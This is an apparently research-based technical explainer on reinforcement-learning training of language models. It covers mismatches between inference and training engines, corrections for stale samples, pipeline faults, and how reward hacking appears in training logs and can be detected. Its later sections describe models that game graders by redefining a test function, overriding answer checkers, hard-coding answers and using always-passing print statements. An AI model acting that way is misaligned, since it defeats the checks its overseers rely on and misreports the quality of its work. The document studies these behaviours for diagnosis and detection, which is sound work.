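A run can collapse even on fresh samples if the inference and training engines compute different probabilities from the same weights. A configuration error can also disable the correction for lag while the logs look normal, and badly constructed training data can cause a collapse unrelated to the samples' age. Shortening the lag can hide some of these faults but does not fix any of them.

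### Different probabilities from identical weights

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. BF16, the usual number format for training language models, uses only seven of its 16 bits for precision, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 twice, rounding to BF16 each time, gives 1. Adding the two small numbers together first and then adding 1 gives 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078.

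Generation and training engines add numbers in different orders because each uses kernels (routines) suited to its own work. The generation engine writes one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole response in parallel. Even a single engine may change the order when the batch size changes. Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, found that the average difference in log-probability between the engines was small, but the largest in a batch could reach about 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. At one point in a response, the generation engine's most likely token was "that", while the training engine's was a colon followed by a line break.

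Mixture-of-experts models amplify these differences, because a rounding error can change which subnetworks (experts) the router selects when two have nearly equal scores. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two engines running a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on responses to 2,048 maths problems. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for an 8-billion-parameter model without experts.

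The importance ratio can hide a large disagreement if the model is confident. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write the mismatch ratio as

$$k = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon},$$

where $p$ is the training engine's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. If $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with a probability of 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 0.99. In a trained mixture-of-experts model, $e^{\varepsilon}$ averaged about 7 and its square averaged 9.2 million, so a few extreme tokens accounted for nearly all of the variance.

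Some mismatches are reporting errors. With top-p sampling, the engine drops the least likely tokens and rescales the rest, so it may draw a token with a probability of 0.56 but record 0.50. Converting a response to text and back can also split it into different tokens. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) recommends recording the probabilities the engine drew from and passing the token IDs directly to the learner.

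### A test at zero lag

Comparing the two engines right after a weight transfer measures their mismatch but does not show whether it harms training. Zhong and colleagues tested for harm using VeXact, a generation engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's. They compared runs that differed only in the generation engine. All the runs used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, with one update per batch, so there was no lag or clipping.

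When a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model was trained with the widely used vLLM engine, its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and the AIME score reached 0.534, so mismatch alone was enough to cause the collapse.

A developer can repeat this test with two runs that differ only in the generation engine. Both should start from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts, transfer weights before every batch, and make one update per batch. If only the ordinary engine's run deteriorates, mismatch is enough to cause the problem. If both deteriorate, something else is the cause, perhaps the learning rate or the grader. The runs must also be long enough, since the vLLM run in the original experiment looked healthy for 280 steps.

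Zhong and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, making several updates per batch. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. When they used vLLM and the learner recomputed the old probabilities, the reward dropped from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, then collapsed to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities instead avoided the collapse to nearly zero, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

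The usual KL log did not show the early decline in the recomputed run. It compared the learner's new probabilities with those the learner had recomputed, so it left out the difference between the engines and stayed nearly flat for 700 steps.

### Remedies and their state in 2026

Yao and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2025, when they reported that vLLM and the training engine FSDP gave different token probabilities for identical weights. They applied truncated importance sampling (TIS) to each token to correct for the difference. In "When Speed Kills Stability", Liu, Li and colleagues later traced the gap to numerical precision, kernels and quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits), and proposed weighting or rejecting whole responses.

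Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, report that correcting with token weights prolongs training but does not fully stabilize it, while correcting with response weights is more stable but slows learning. The implementations they examined also require an extra forward pass, which they estimate adds about 25% to training compute. And because the corrections optimize the model for the training engine, the model may perform less well on the generation engine that will serve it to users.

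**Token weights** have since become more selective. Yu and colleagues replace the fixed cap on the mismatch ratio with

$$1 + \lambda(1-p),$$

which is tighter for more confident tokens. ($\lambda$ sets how large a disagreement the method allows.) Their method had the highest average accuracy of those they tested on three mixture-of-experts models. *QaRL* (2026) keeps the mismatch weight separate from the PPO ratio, so that each corrects a different change in probability. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, combining token truncation with the rejection of badly mismatched responses came close to VeXact's results. But without an exact engine for comparison, they found the choice of thresholds largely arbitrary.

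**More precise numbers** reduce the mismatch at its source. Qi and colleagues switched both engines from BF16 to FP16, another 16-bit format that uses ten bits for precision. In the earlier sum, both orders of addition give 1.0059 in FP16. FP16 covers a narrower range, so very small gradients can round to zero. To avoid this, developers multiply the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divide the gradients by it afterwards. FP16 improved training reward across several algorithms and model families, and Dirhoussi and colleagues (2026) also found that it helped. However, many developers now generate with eight-bit numbers to save time, as *FP8-RL* (2026) describes, and this increases the mismatch again.

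Ma and colleagues' **routing replay** (R3) halved the KL divergence between the engines to 0.00075, close to that of the model without experts, and slowed training by 3.45%. R3 was still used in 2026, including in Yang and colleagues' lag experiments. With stale samples, though, replaying the sampler's selection makes the learner use experts that an older router chose and its current router might no longer select. Changing the weights mid-response complicates this further because different versions of the router then choose experts for different parts of the response.

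**Exact kernels** eliminate the numerical mismatch but require both engines to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down. Developers were still working to reduce this slowdown in 2026, for example with VeXact and the kernels in DeepSeek-V4.

Marek and Ryabinin proposed a newer remedy, score centering, in September 2026. It subtracts from each token's $\nabla\log\pi$ the average over all possible next tokens, weighted by the sampler's probabilities. If the sampler and learner assign the same probabilities, this average is zero, so a constant advantage has no effect. Suppose instead that the sampler gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.50 and the learner gives it 0.49. With the log-odds as the only parameter, the average is 0.50 × 0.51 − 0.50 × 0.49 = 0.01. Without centering, an advantage of +1 for both tokens would then raise the first token's probability although neither token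 is better.

Li, Zhou and Lan tested these corrections separately against mismatch and lag by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model for 40 updates on Countdown, an arithmetic task. In the mismatch test, the sampler used eight-bit numbers but always had current weights. In the lag test, it used BF16 but kept the initial weights throughout. The table gives test accuracy in percent, which was 8.2 before training and 46.5 after training without either problem.

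| Correction | Eight-bit sampler, current weights | BF16 sampler, old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| PPO clip against recomputed probabilities | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| TIS, cap 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| TIS with centering | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Score centering fully corrected the eight-bit sampler's mismatch but did worse than TIS on stale samples. The mismatch stayed near 0.02 per token in log-probability, while the log-probability difference due to lag kept growing. These runs were short, so the mismatch could still change later in training.

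The paper's method, discrepancy-lag correction (DLC), treats mismatch and lag separately. It rescores each response on the training engine with the sampler's weights, centres the gradient to correct for mismatch, and clips only the lag ratio. When the effective sample size of the lag ratio falls below half the batch, DLC sends new weights to the sampler. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a stale sampler, DLC reached 51.9%, against 57.6% for on-policy training. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) with the same rule for sending weights averaged 36.6% because one of its three runs collapsed.

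### Four faults that changed a comparison

A pipeline can also fail to apply a correction that its configuration appears to enable. In October 2026, Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, described four faults that changed or confused his own comparison of methods for stale data. He was testing self-anchored normalization (SAN), which needs no sampler probabilities. For a token with surprisal $\ell_t = -\log\pi(y_t)$ in a response whose mean surprisal is $\bar S$, SAN uses the weight

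$$w_t = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\bar S}{\ell_t}\right).$$

A token four times as surprising as the response's average therefore gets a weight of 0.25. SAN at first beat TIS and PPO clipping in both training systems he used, the verl library and a small single-GPU trainer.

The first fault was in the PPO ratio. The learner recomputed the "old" probabilities at the start of each update and made only one update per batch, so clipping never took effect and the runs were in fact uncorrected GRPO. No tokens were clipped in any of the 21 runs, although the KL divergence between sampler and learner reached 7 to 9 per token at an interval of 96 updates. At a KL of 7, the learner's probability for a sampled token was typically about a thousandth of the sampler's.

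The table gives final accuracy on GSM8K after 100 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with the configuration corrected. SAN⁺ is a variant that also uses a frozen copy of the initial model. Where three values appear, each comes from a different order of the training data, and the orders are listed in the same sequence throughout.

| Method | New weights every 64 updates | New weights every 96 updates |
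|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected GRPO | 0.743, 0.778, 0.777 | 0.114, 0.280, 0.099 |
| TIS, cap 2 | 0.763, 0.785, 0.808 | 0.764, 0.781, 0.785 |
| SAN | 0.805, 0.806, 0.787 | 0.738 |
| SAN⁺ | 0.791, 0.792, 0.784 | 0.773, 0.752, 0.772 |

At an interval of 96, uncorrected GRPO reached 73% to 74% accuracy before dropping after update 80. Someone who believed the clip was active would have concluded that PPO clipping fails at this lag, although the experiment had not tested clipping. At an interval of 64, final accuracy did not reveal the fault.

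The second fault affected only TIS. The launch script stored the data seed in a variable, then overwrote that variable when it enabled importance sampling. The three TIS runs at an interval of 64 therefore used the same data order, while the other methods used three different orders. Restoring the seeds raised two of the TIS results and left the SAN methods ahead by an average of only 0.9 points.

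In the single-GPU trainer, a queue was supposed to supply data 32 updates old. While the queue filled, it kept returning its first batch, so the first 33 updates trained on the same 48 responses. The logged age of the data still rose from 0 to 32 as planned. All four original TIS runs fell to a reward of nearly zero, but only after update 50, when the repetition had already ended.

Pan then filled the queue with different batches before training began. TIS reached a reward of 0.70 in both new runs, with test accuracies of 68.4% and 67.2%, while SAN's test accuracies were 75.4% and 77.0%. Repeated data does not always have such a drastic effect. With the faulty queue, TIS still scored 0.821 on a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.569 on a 7-billion-parameter model.

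The fourth fault affected only the interpretation of the results. SAN⁺ and another variant were supposed to differ from SAN only in the reference value for each token's weight, but the code also divided their losses by different quantities. The comparison therefore could not show which change caused a difference in accuracy.

### The seven checks

Pan turned these faults into a checklist:

1. Log the ratio of the learner's probability to the one the sampler recorded, along with the share of clipped tokens. A share of exactly zero despite lag suggests that the ratio uses recomputed probabilities.
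2. Print the configuration each run actually received, including the data seed, and compare the order of the prompts.
3. Record which batch each update uses as well as its age, and count the distinct batches.
4. Run each loss on a fixed input and compare its value and gradient with the written equation.
5. Find the settings at which each baseline becomes unstable before comparing methods.
6. Compare methods in pairs with the same seed.
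7. Read the launch scripts and logs line by line against each claim.

Decoupled PPO deliberately recomputes the old probabilities and corrects for the sampler separately, so recomputing them is not always wrong. Pan reports that the importance-corrected baselines in five published studies of stale data, including those by Song and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues, use the sampler's probabilities. This fault therefore does not appear to explain those studies' findings.

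### Stable TIS runs and collapses at shorter lags

These TIS runs stayed stable while the sampler fell up to 95 updates behind. But Huang and colleagues saw TIS collapse at maximum lags of 10 to 12, and Li, Zhou and Lan saw it begin to fail at step 11 on one model but not on a smaller one.

| Source | Model and task | Lag in updates | Result with TIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, verl | 1.5B, GSM8K | 0 to 95 | Stable for 100 updates |
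| Pan, single GPU | 1.5B, GSM8K | Rises to 32, then constant | Stable for 100 updates |
| Li, Zhou and Lan | 0.6B, Countdown | 0 to 39 | Rose from 8.2% to 20.9% |
| Li, Zhou and Lan | 1.7B, Countdown | 0 to 39 | Fell from 33.4% to 0.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.5B, GSM8K | Mixed, up to 12 | Collapsed |

The cap does not explain the difference, since Pan capped token weights at 2, as did Li, Zhou and Lan, and Huang and colleagues also tested that setting. A more likely explanation is how far the learner moved. In the failing 1.7-billion-parameter run, the ESS of the lag ratio fell below half at step 11, when the model began to diverge from on-policy training. Pan gives no ESS for the stable TIS runs, so there is no common measure of staleness.

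The verl runs also had a KL penalty that pulled the learner towards the initial model. For the first 96 updates at the longer interval, that model was the sampler, so the penalty directly limited the effect of lag. The penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because TIS also learned in the single-GPU trainer, which had no penalty. That trainer used the same numerical routines for generation and learning, whereas Huang and colleagues deliberately chose hardware with a large mismatch between the two.

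A hundred updates may also be too few. At an interval of 64, uncorrected GRPO looked healthy after 100 updates, but in a run of 300 it peaked at 0.822 and ended at 0.723. Pan did not run TIS for that long on verl. At an interval of 96, the sampler received new weights only once in the 100-update run, just before it ended, so the experiment could not show drift building up over several transfers.

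The comparison therefore cannot show whether TIS is safe at a given lag, or whether the earlier collapses came from lag, mismatch or a faulty set-up. Pan's results show that a correctly configured TIS run can train at long lags without collapsing, but he did not repeat the experiments that collapsed. Repeating one of them with his checks, changing one setting at a time and logging the ESS, would be more informative than comparing lags across studies.

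### Training samples with long shared beginnings

The data can cause a collapse even when the probabilities and the loss are correct. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen Team trained models to predict how an environment, such as a terminal or website, would respond to an agent's next action. A trajectory with many turns could supply many training samples. The prompt for turn 10 contained the first nine turns, and the prompt for turn 11 contained the first ten.

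Training on all these samples made the model collapse quickly. The Qwen Team attributes the collapse to the long prefixes the samples shared, and relates it to a known failure in training agents, in which rewards lose their variety and the policy degenerates. Training on only one randomly chosen turn per trajectory solved the problem.

The trajectories in the final training set averaged 13.4 turns, so a batch of 134 samples that included every turn of its trajectories would come from only about ten trajectories. The samples would look like 134 separate prompts, but many would repeat nearly the same context, so their gradients would probably be similar.

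The Qwen Team's account does not report measurements of the collapse or how stale the samples were, so it cannot show whether lag made the problem worse. Because every sample is different, counting distinct batches would not reveal the overlap, so the pipeline has to record which trajectory each sample came from. Repeating the run at the same lag with one turn per trajectory would show whether the shared beginnings were necessary for the collapse.

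## How the discovery of an exploit shows in training logs

A reward curve can look strange even when the samples are fresh, the engines match and the data is varied, because the training grader may accept wrong work. When a policy discovers how to exploit this, the training score usually rises, sometimes within a few dozen updates, while an independent measure of task performance stalls or falls. The rise looks sudden mainly because the exploit is at first too rare to see in the logs.

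### From one lucky response to most of the batch

Suppose a model fails every honest attempt at a set of hard coding problems, but one response in 1,000 passes by exploiting a flaw in the tests. With 64 groups of eight responses per batch, such a response appears about once every two updates. As the only success in its group, it gets the advantage of about +2.65 from the earlier example, and each of the seven honest attempts gets about −0.38. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so the update can also make the exploit more likely on other problems. The exploit then appears more often in later batches, and each appearance reinforces it further.

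A simple model gives the speed of this process. Let the exploit's log-odds be the only parameter, let $p$ be its current probability, and suppose that nothing else earns a reward. If a share $q$ of a group's responses use the exploit, the rewards have a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and the group's average gradient is

$$q\cdot\frac{1-q}{s}\cdot(1-p) \;+\; (1-q)\cdot\frac{-q}{s}\cdot(-p) \;=\; s.$$

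While the exploit is rare, the probability that a group of $G$ responses contains one exploiting response is about $Gp$, and $s$ is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ in such a group. The average gradient over all groups is therefore about $p\sqrt{G-1}$, or $2.65p$ for groups of eight. Because the gradient grows with $p$, the exploit spreads faster than exponentially at first. The table shows how long each stage takes if every update adds the average gradient to the log-odds.

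| Exploit's share of responses | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | About 340 |
| 1% to 10% | About 38 |
| 10% to 50% | About 7 |
| 50% to 90% | About 6 |

During the first 340 updates, the expected reward rises by less than one percentage point, which is hard to see when a batch of 512 responses has a standard error of 0.4 points. It then rises from 1% to 90% over the next 50 updates. A smaller learning rate would lengthen all four stages by roughly the same factor.

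The reward curve then levels off near the maximum. If all eight responses in a group use the exploit, every advantage is zero. If seven use it and the eighth tries to solve the task but fails, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65. A genuine solution gets no more reward than the exploit, so the reward doesn't push the model back towards solving the task.

Exploits spread more slowly on prompts the model can already solve. If four of eight responses are genuine solutions, one is an exploit and three fail, the exploit's advantage is only +0.77. Stale samples can also slow the spread, because the sampler keeps producing the exploit at its old rate until the next weight transfer. Clipping limits how much the probability of the exploit's rare tokens can rise between transfers. The logged reward would then climb in larger but less frequent steps.

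*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports several of these effects in real training, based on 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode programming problems with a planted loophole. The models had 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a test function, `run_tests()`, without showing it, and a response could earn full reward by defining its own version. Sampling more responses per prompt could make widespread hacking start earlier. The simple model predicts this, since going from 16 to 64 responses roughly doubles the gradient on a rare exploit. Training on easy problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The paper suggests this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

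Cheating learned on one task can also carry over to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could cheat by overriding the program that checked their answers. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval, a separate coding test, was 0.03 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, the models hard-coded answers to the visible tests, so the behavior that carried over was broader than the original exploit.

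### Phase transitions and overoptimization

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied agents trained on flawed rewards in four simulated settings, including traffic control and pandemic policy. Across agents of increasing capability, the flawed reward sometimes kept rising while performance on the intended goal dropped sharply. In one traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, larger networks learned to keep cars waiting on a slip road so that the cars already on the motorway could drive fast. The paper calls these sharp drops phase transitions. They appeared in comparisons between agents, so they do not show that one agent's reward curve must jump during training.

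Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a smoother pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to imitate its scores. When they optimized a language model against an imitation, the imitation's score kept rising while the large model's score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the large model's score in reinforcement learning followed

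$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines gradually from there. A learned reward model can have many small errors to exploit, whereas a test suite may have one loophole that either works or does not. That difference may explain why some exploits appear as a bend in the curve and others as a jump.

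### When the training score and a clean score diverge

The best evidence on timing comes from experiments that plant a known flaw in the grader. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. A language model judged each response against a list of criteria. A second judge checked for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of the response itself, and the training reward was

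$$\text{training score} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The experimenters could therefore see both scores at every step, while the policy received only their sum.

They date the onset of hacking to the first step at which both the gap between the two scores and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature exceed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result. In the table, the odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. The last column gives the trained model's score on a benchmark for its own task.

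| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

After onset, the training score kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. Training without a planted feature raised the health benchmark score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction benchmark score from 31.7 to 33.3, and every hacked model ended below its clean counterpart.

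The policy found a feature sooner when good responses already tended to contain it. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary learning makes such features more common before the bonus becomes the main influence. Within each task, hacking always began earlier for features with higher odds ratios, but six runs are too few to establish a rule. No hacking appeared in two further settings, blessing phrases in the instruction task and a fixed format in the health task. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to discover the bonus.

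Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same divergence in models that answer questions about images. The models had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but one reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusal. As reward rose in the 2-billion-parameter model, a much larger model used as an independent judge rated its responses lower and lower. Their final rating was 0.98 points below the starting model's on a ten-point scale, and the judge classed 42.6% of them as hacks. The share of hacks was 18.3% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but more than half of its responses were still worse than before training. Adding a check against reference answers reduced the share to 25.5% in the small model and 11.9% in the largest.

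Yao and colleagues also measured whether the gains in reward came from hacks. Their newly rewarded failure rate is the share of hacks among responses that earn more training reward than the starting model's response to the same prompt. Suppose 43 of 100 responses are hacks, 50 of the 100 earn more than before, and 30 of those 50 are hacks. The rate is then 60%, compared with 43% overall, so the gains are concentrated on hacks. They found this pattern in four settings, with models of 2 and 32 billion parameters and with both rewards. They conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The rate alone does not prove this, because the starting model's response may already have been a hack with a lower score.

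The choice of algorithm also affected how often the models hacked the reward. In a stress test, one exact refusal phrase earned +5 and everything else −1. The judge classed 48% to 53% of responses as hacks after GRPO training and 67% to 68% after RLOO, which uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline. Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to its normalization, which dilutes extreme rewards. In a group of eight, a lone +5 gets an advantage of 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO, which does not normalize. If the rewards are 1 and 0 instead, a lone 1 gets 2.65 under GRPO but only 1 under RLOO, so GRPO's lower hack rate may not extend to pass-or-fail rewards.

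### A search agent with a rising reward and falling accuracy

Planted loopholes allow clean experiments, but developers usually encounter exploits they did not plan. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes one in a search agent. The reward combined the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, a bonus for basing the answer on retrieved passages, and penalties for excessive, repeated or malformed searches. Because these terms were added independently, a wrong answer could still earn the bonus and avoid the penalties.

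| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Search behaviour improving |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Responses too long and cut off |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit already doubled |

The account is inconsistent about the order of events. According to the text, reward and accuracy diverged around step 1,302, but the table shows that accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. The numbers are consistent with an exploit that spread between steps 500 and 1,000, followed by a collapse at step 1,302.

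It is less clear that the exploit caused the collapse. Verma blames the structure of the reward, because doubling the length limit did not prevent a second collapse. Verma reports that the hacking stopped once the bonus and penalties counted only to the extent that the answer was correct. But in a later comparison, a run with the original additive reward did not collapse, although its performance declined. The additive reward therefore explains the loss of accuracy better than the collapse.

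The evidence comes from Verma's runs alone, and the account does not give the number of questions behind the two accuracy figures. A fall of 6.9 points would exceed the 95% margin of about five points if there were 500 questions at each step, but would be well within the margin of about 19 points if there were 36, as in some of Verma's other evaluations. Logging each reward term separately is useful either way, because it shows whether correctness or something else is driving the total.

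### Signals proposed for early detection

Before training starts, SimHack predicts the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks. It tracks the probabilities of correct, hacked and other responses for each prompt. It draws simulated responses, weights them by their GRPO advantages and updates the probabilities. It uses real training runs to set the strength of these updates, including how much hacking on one prompt increases hacking on others. Repeating the simulation gives a range of onset times.

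Deng, Bie and Ponomareva fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and tested it on eight unseen configurations of the 4-billion-parameter model. The configurations differed in prompt order, learning rate and responses per prompt, and each had ten real runs for comparison. SimHack's estimate of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average, while an estimate from five real runs of the same configuration was off by 23.5%.

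One of the eight configurations had an error of zero for both methods, probably because its runs never reached onset and counted as ending at the last step. Without that configuration, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. For the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most for deciding when to stop a run, SimHack was only slightly better than the five real runs. The main test used the `run_tests()` loophole in both models, and none of the configurations varied the age of the samples. The predictions could be less accurate for a new exploit or a large lag.

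SimHack also showed that the initial hacking rate alone poorly predicts the time to onset, because some policies that hacked more often before training took longer to reach it. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post by the company Prime Intellect, likewise argues that developers should treat hacking as a problem of training dynamics as well as of badly specified rewards.

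The direction in which the weights have moved can signal that a run has discovered an exploit. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the dominant direction of the weight change from initialization to step 20 with that from initialization to step 80. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.2 lower in a run that learned an exploit. In some layers of the hacking run, it fell below 0.1. This measure differs from the gradient similarity used to study collapse, which compares two consecutive updates.

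The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems with a planted loophole and describe the work as preliminary. The experiment does not establish an early warning, because the training score reached its ceiling of about 0.9 by around step 50, before the second measurement at step 80. Learning a new but legitimate method might also turn the direction. The evidence for prevention is stronger. The researchers estimated trusted directions from a brief period of clean supervised training and kept later gradients within them. After two passes through the data, the true reward was 0.51 to 0.53, compared with zero in ordinary training.

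In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) probed whether a model could assess correctness, predict which responses its grader would accept, and reason about gaps between the two. They report that a score based on these probes forecast the onset and severity of hacking while visible hacks were still rare.

*Predictable GRPO* (2026) compares progress on held-out problems with progress in training and treats a persistent shortfall on the held-out problems as a sign of hacking. Two models trained with groups of four showed this shortfall throughout. Ordinary overfitting would also produce it, so the developer would still have to read the responses to tell the two apart.

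Wang and colleagues automated that reading with a language-model agent that compared early and late responses without access to the clean score. The best version of this detector dated the onset of hacking in six hacked runs to within 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed three of the six. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it does not measure how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

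### Exploits without the usual pattern

Some exploits are already common before reinforcement learning begins, so the training log does not show their discovery. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), hacks made up 56.2% of the test responses that the grader accepted from a model after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO training on only 320 further responses raised the grader's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% and cut correctness from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five seeds. The gap between them grew from 39 to 97 percentage points. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends subtracting the initial gap to separate the grader's existing error from what training adds.

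An exploit that is hard for the model to produce can also spread slowly, and its gradual curve could easily be mistaken for ordinary learning. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B could produce the rewarded format on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In training, the model's share of high-scoring responses took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

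Hacking may decline temporarily before it takes over. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on LeetCode problems in a setting where they could rewrite the tests. The models first replaced the tests' assertions, then returned to legitimate attempts, and finally hacked the tests again with print statements that always passed. This pattern appeared in all five seeds of both models. A developer who stopped monitoring during the middle phase would have wrongly concluded that the hacking had ended.

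The independent measure does not always fall, either. An exploit can raise the training score without changing the quality of the work, or real learning can outweigh the harm. Two of the hacked health models in the table scored higher than the untrained model's 42.8, so a comparison with the untrained model alone would have hidden how much worse they did than models with clean training. In a chart-reading test by Yao and colleagues, a reward for format alone rose 4.7-fold and accuracy rose 1.1-fold, while the independent judge's rating of the responses declined. That run could look like slow progress or hacking, depending on which independent measure the developer uses.

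Finally, the independent measure may share the grader's weakness. The model trained to praise itself in the instruction task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a language model as judge, compared with 8.5 after clean training. Yet its score for following instructions was almost ten points lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge gave higher scores for some of the same habits as the training reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by using three judges from different model families. But if all three score confident or lengthy answers more highly, a policy that learns to write them will still appear to have improved.

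## Testing whether a strange reward curve comes from stale samples or from an exploit

Five tests can distinguish a lag problem from an exploit. The first takes about as much compute as a few training updates and the last requires a dozen or more partial reruns, but the first two are often enough. Pan's set-up checks should come before all five, because a clip that never takes effect or a queue that repeats one batch can produce the same curves.

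### Test 1: score fresh samples with two graders

The developer takes the learner's weights from just before the event and from some time after it, and has each checkpoint answer the same few hundred prompts with the sampling settings used in training. The training grader and an independent measure, such as hidden tests, then score every response. Lag cannot affect these scores, because each checkpoint is scored on samples it generated itself. The queue cannot affect them either, as long as the developer waits for the longest responses to finish.

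If the logged reward jumped but the fresh scores hardly differ between the two checkpoints, the jump came from lag or from the mix of rollouts. If the fresh training score rose but the independent score did not, the policy has probably found an exploit. If both fell, the policy got worse, but the test does not show why.

The most useful figure is the false-pass rate, the share of responses that pass the training grader but fail the independent measure. With 500 independent responses and a rate of 5%, the standard error is 1 percentage point. If none of the 500 is a false pass, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Even a clean result does not stay valid for long. In the earlier example of a spreading exploit, the rate would rise from 0.6% to 90% in about 75 updates.

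The change in this rate matters more than its level. In a second set of runs in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the grader accepted 80.5% of responses before reinforcement learning, although only 31.2% were correct. After the model had trained on 320 responses, the grader accepted 98.8% and only 0.5% were correct. A single check at the start would have shown that the grader was faulty, but not how training would affect the error.

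A flat training score also needs this test. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that held the training reward near a set threshold while the score from a more reliable "gold" reward model kept changing.

Sampling several responses per prompt can reveal changes that an average doesn't show. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) reports both the average accuracy over 16 responses and the share of prompts with at least one success. A prompt with success rate $p$ has at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^{16}$. A policy that solves every prompt 10% of the time therefore scores 10% on the first measure and 81% on the second, while a policy that always solves a tenth of the prompts and never the rest scores 10% on both. If training turned the first policy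 into the second, it would lose nearly all its variety, but the reward curve could stay flat.

### Test 2: read the samples whose reward changed

Next, the developer pairs the two checkpoints' responses by prompt and reads those that went from fail to pass, or from pass to fail. If 30% of the newly accepted responses are exploits, a random sample of 20 will almost certainly include at least one exploit. If only 2% are, the chance is 33%, so it helps to read the false passes first. Hiding which checkpoint produced each response makes the reader less likely to find only what they expect.

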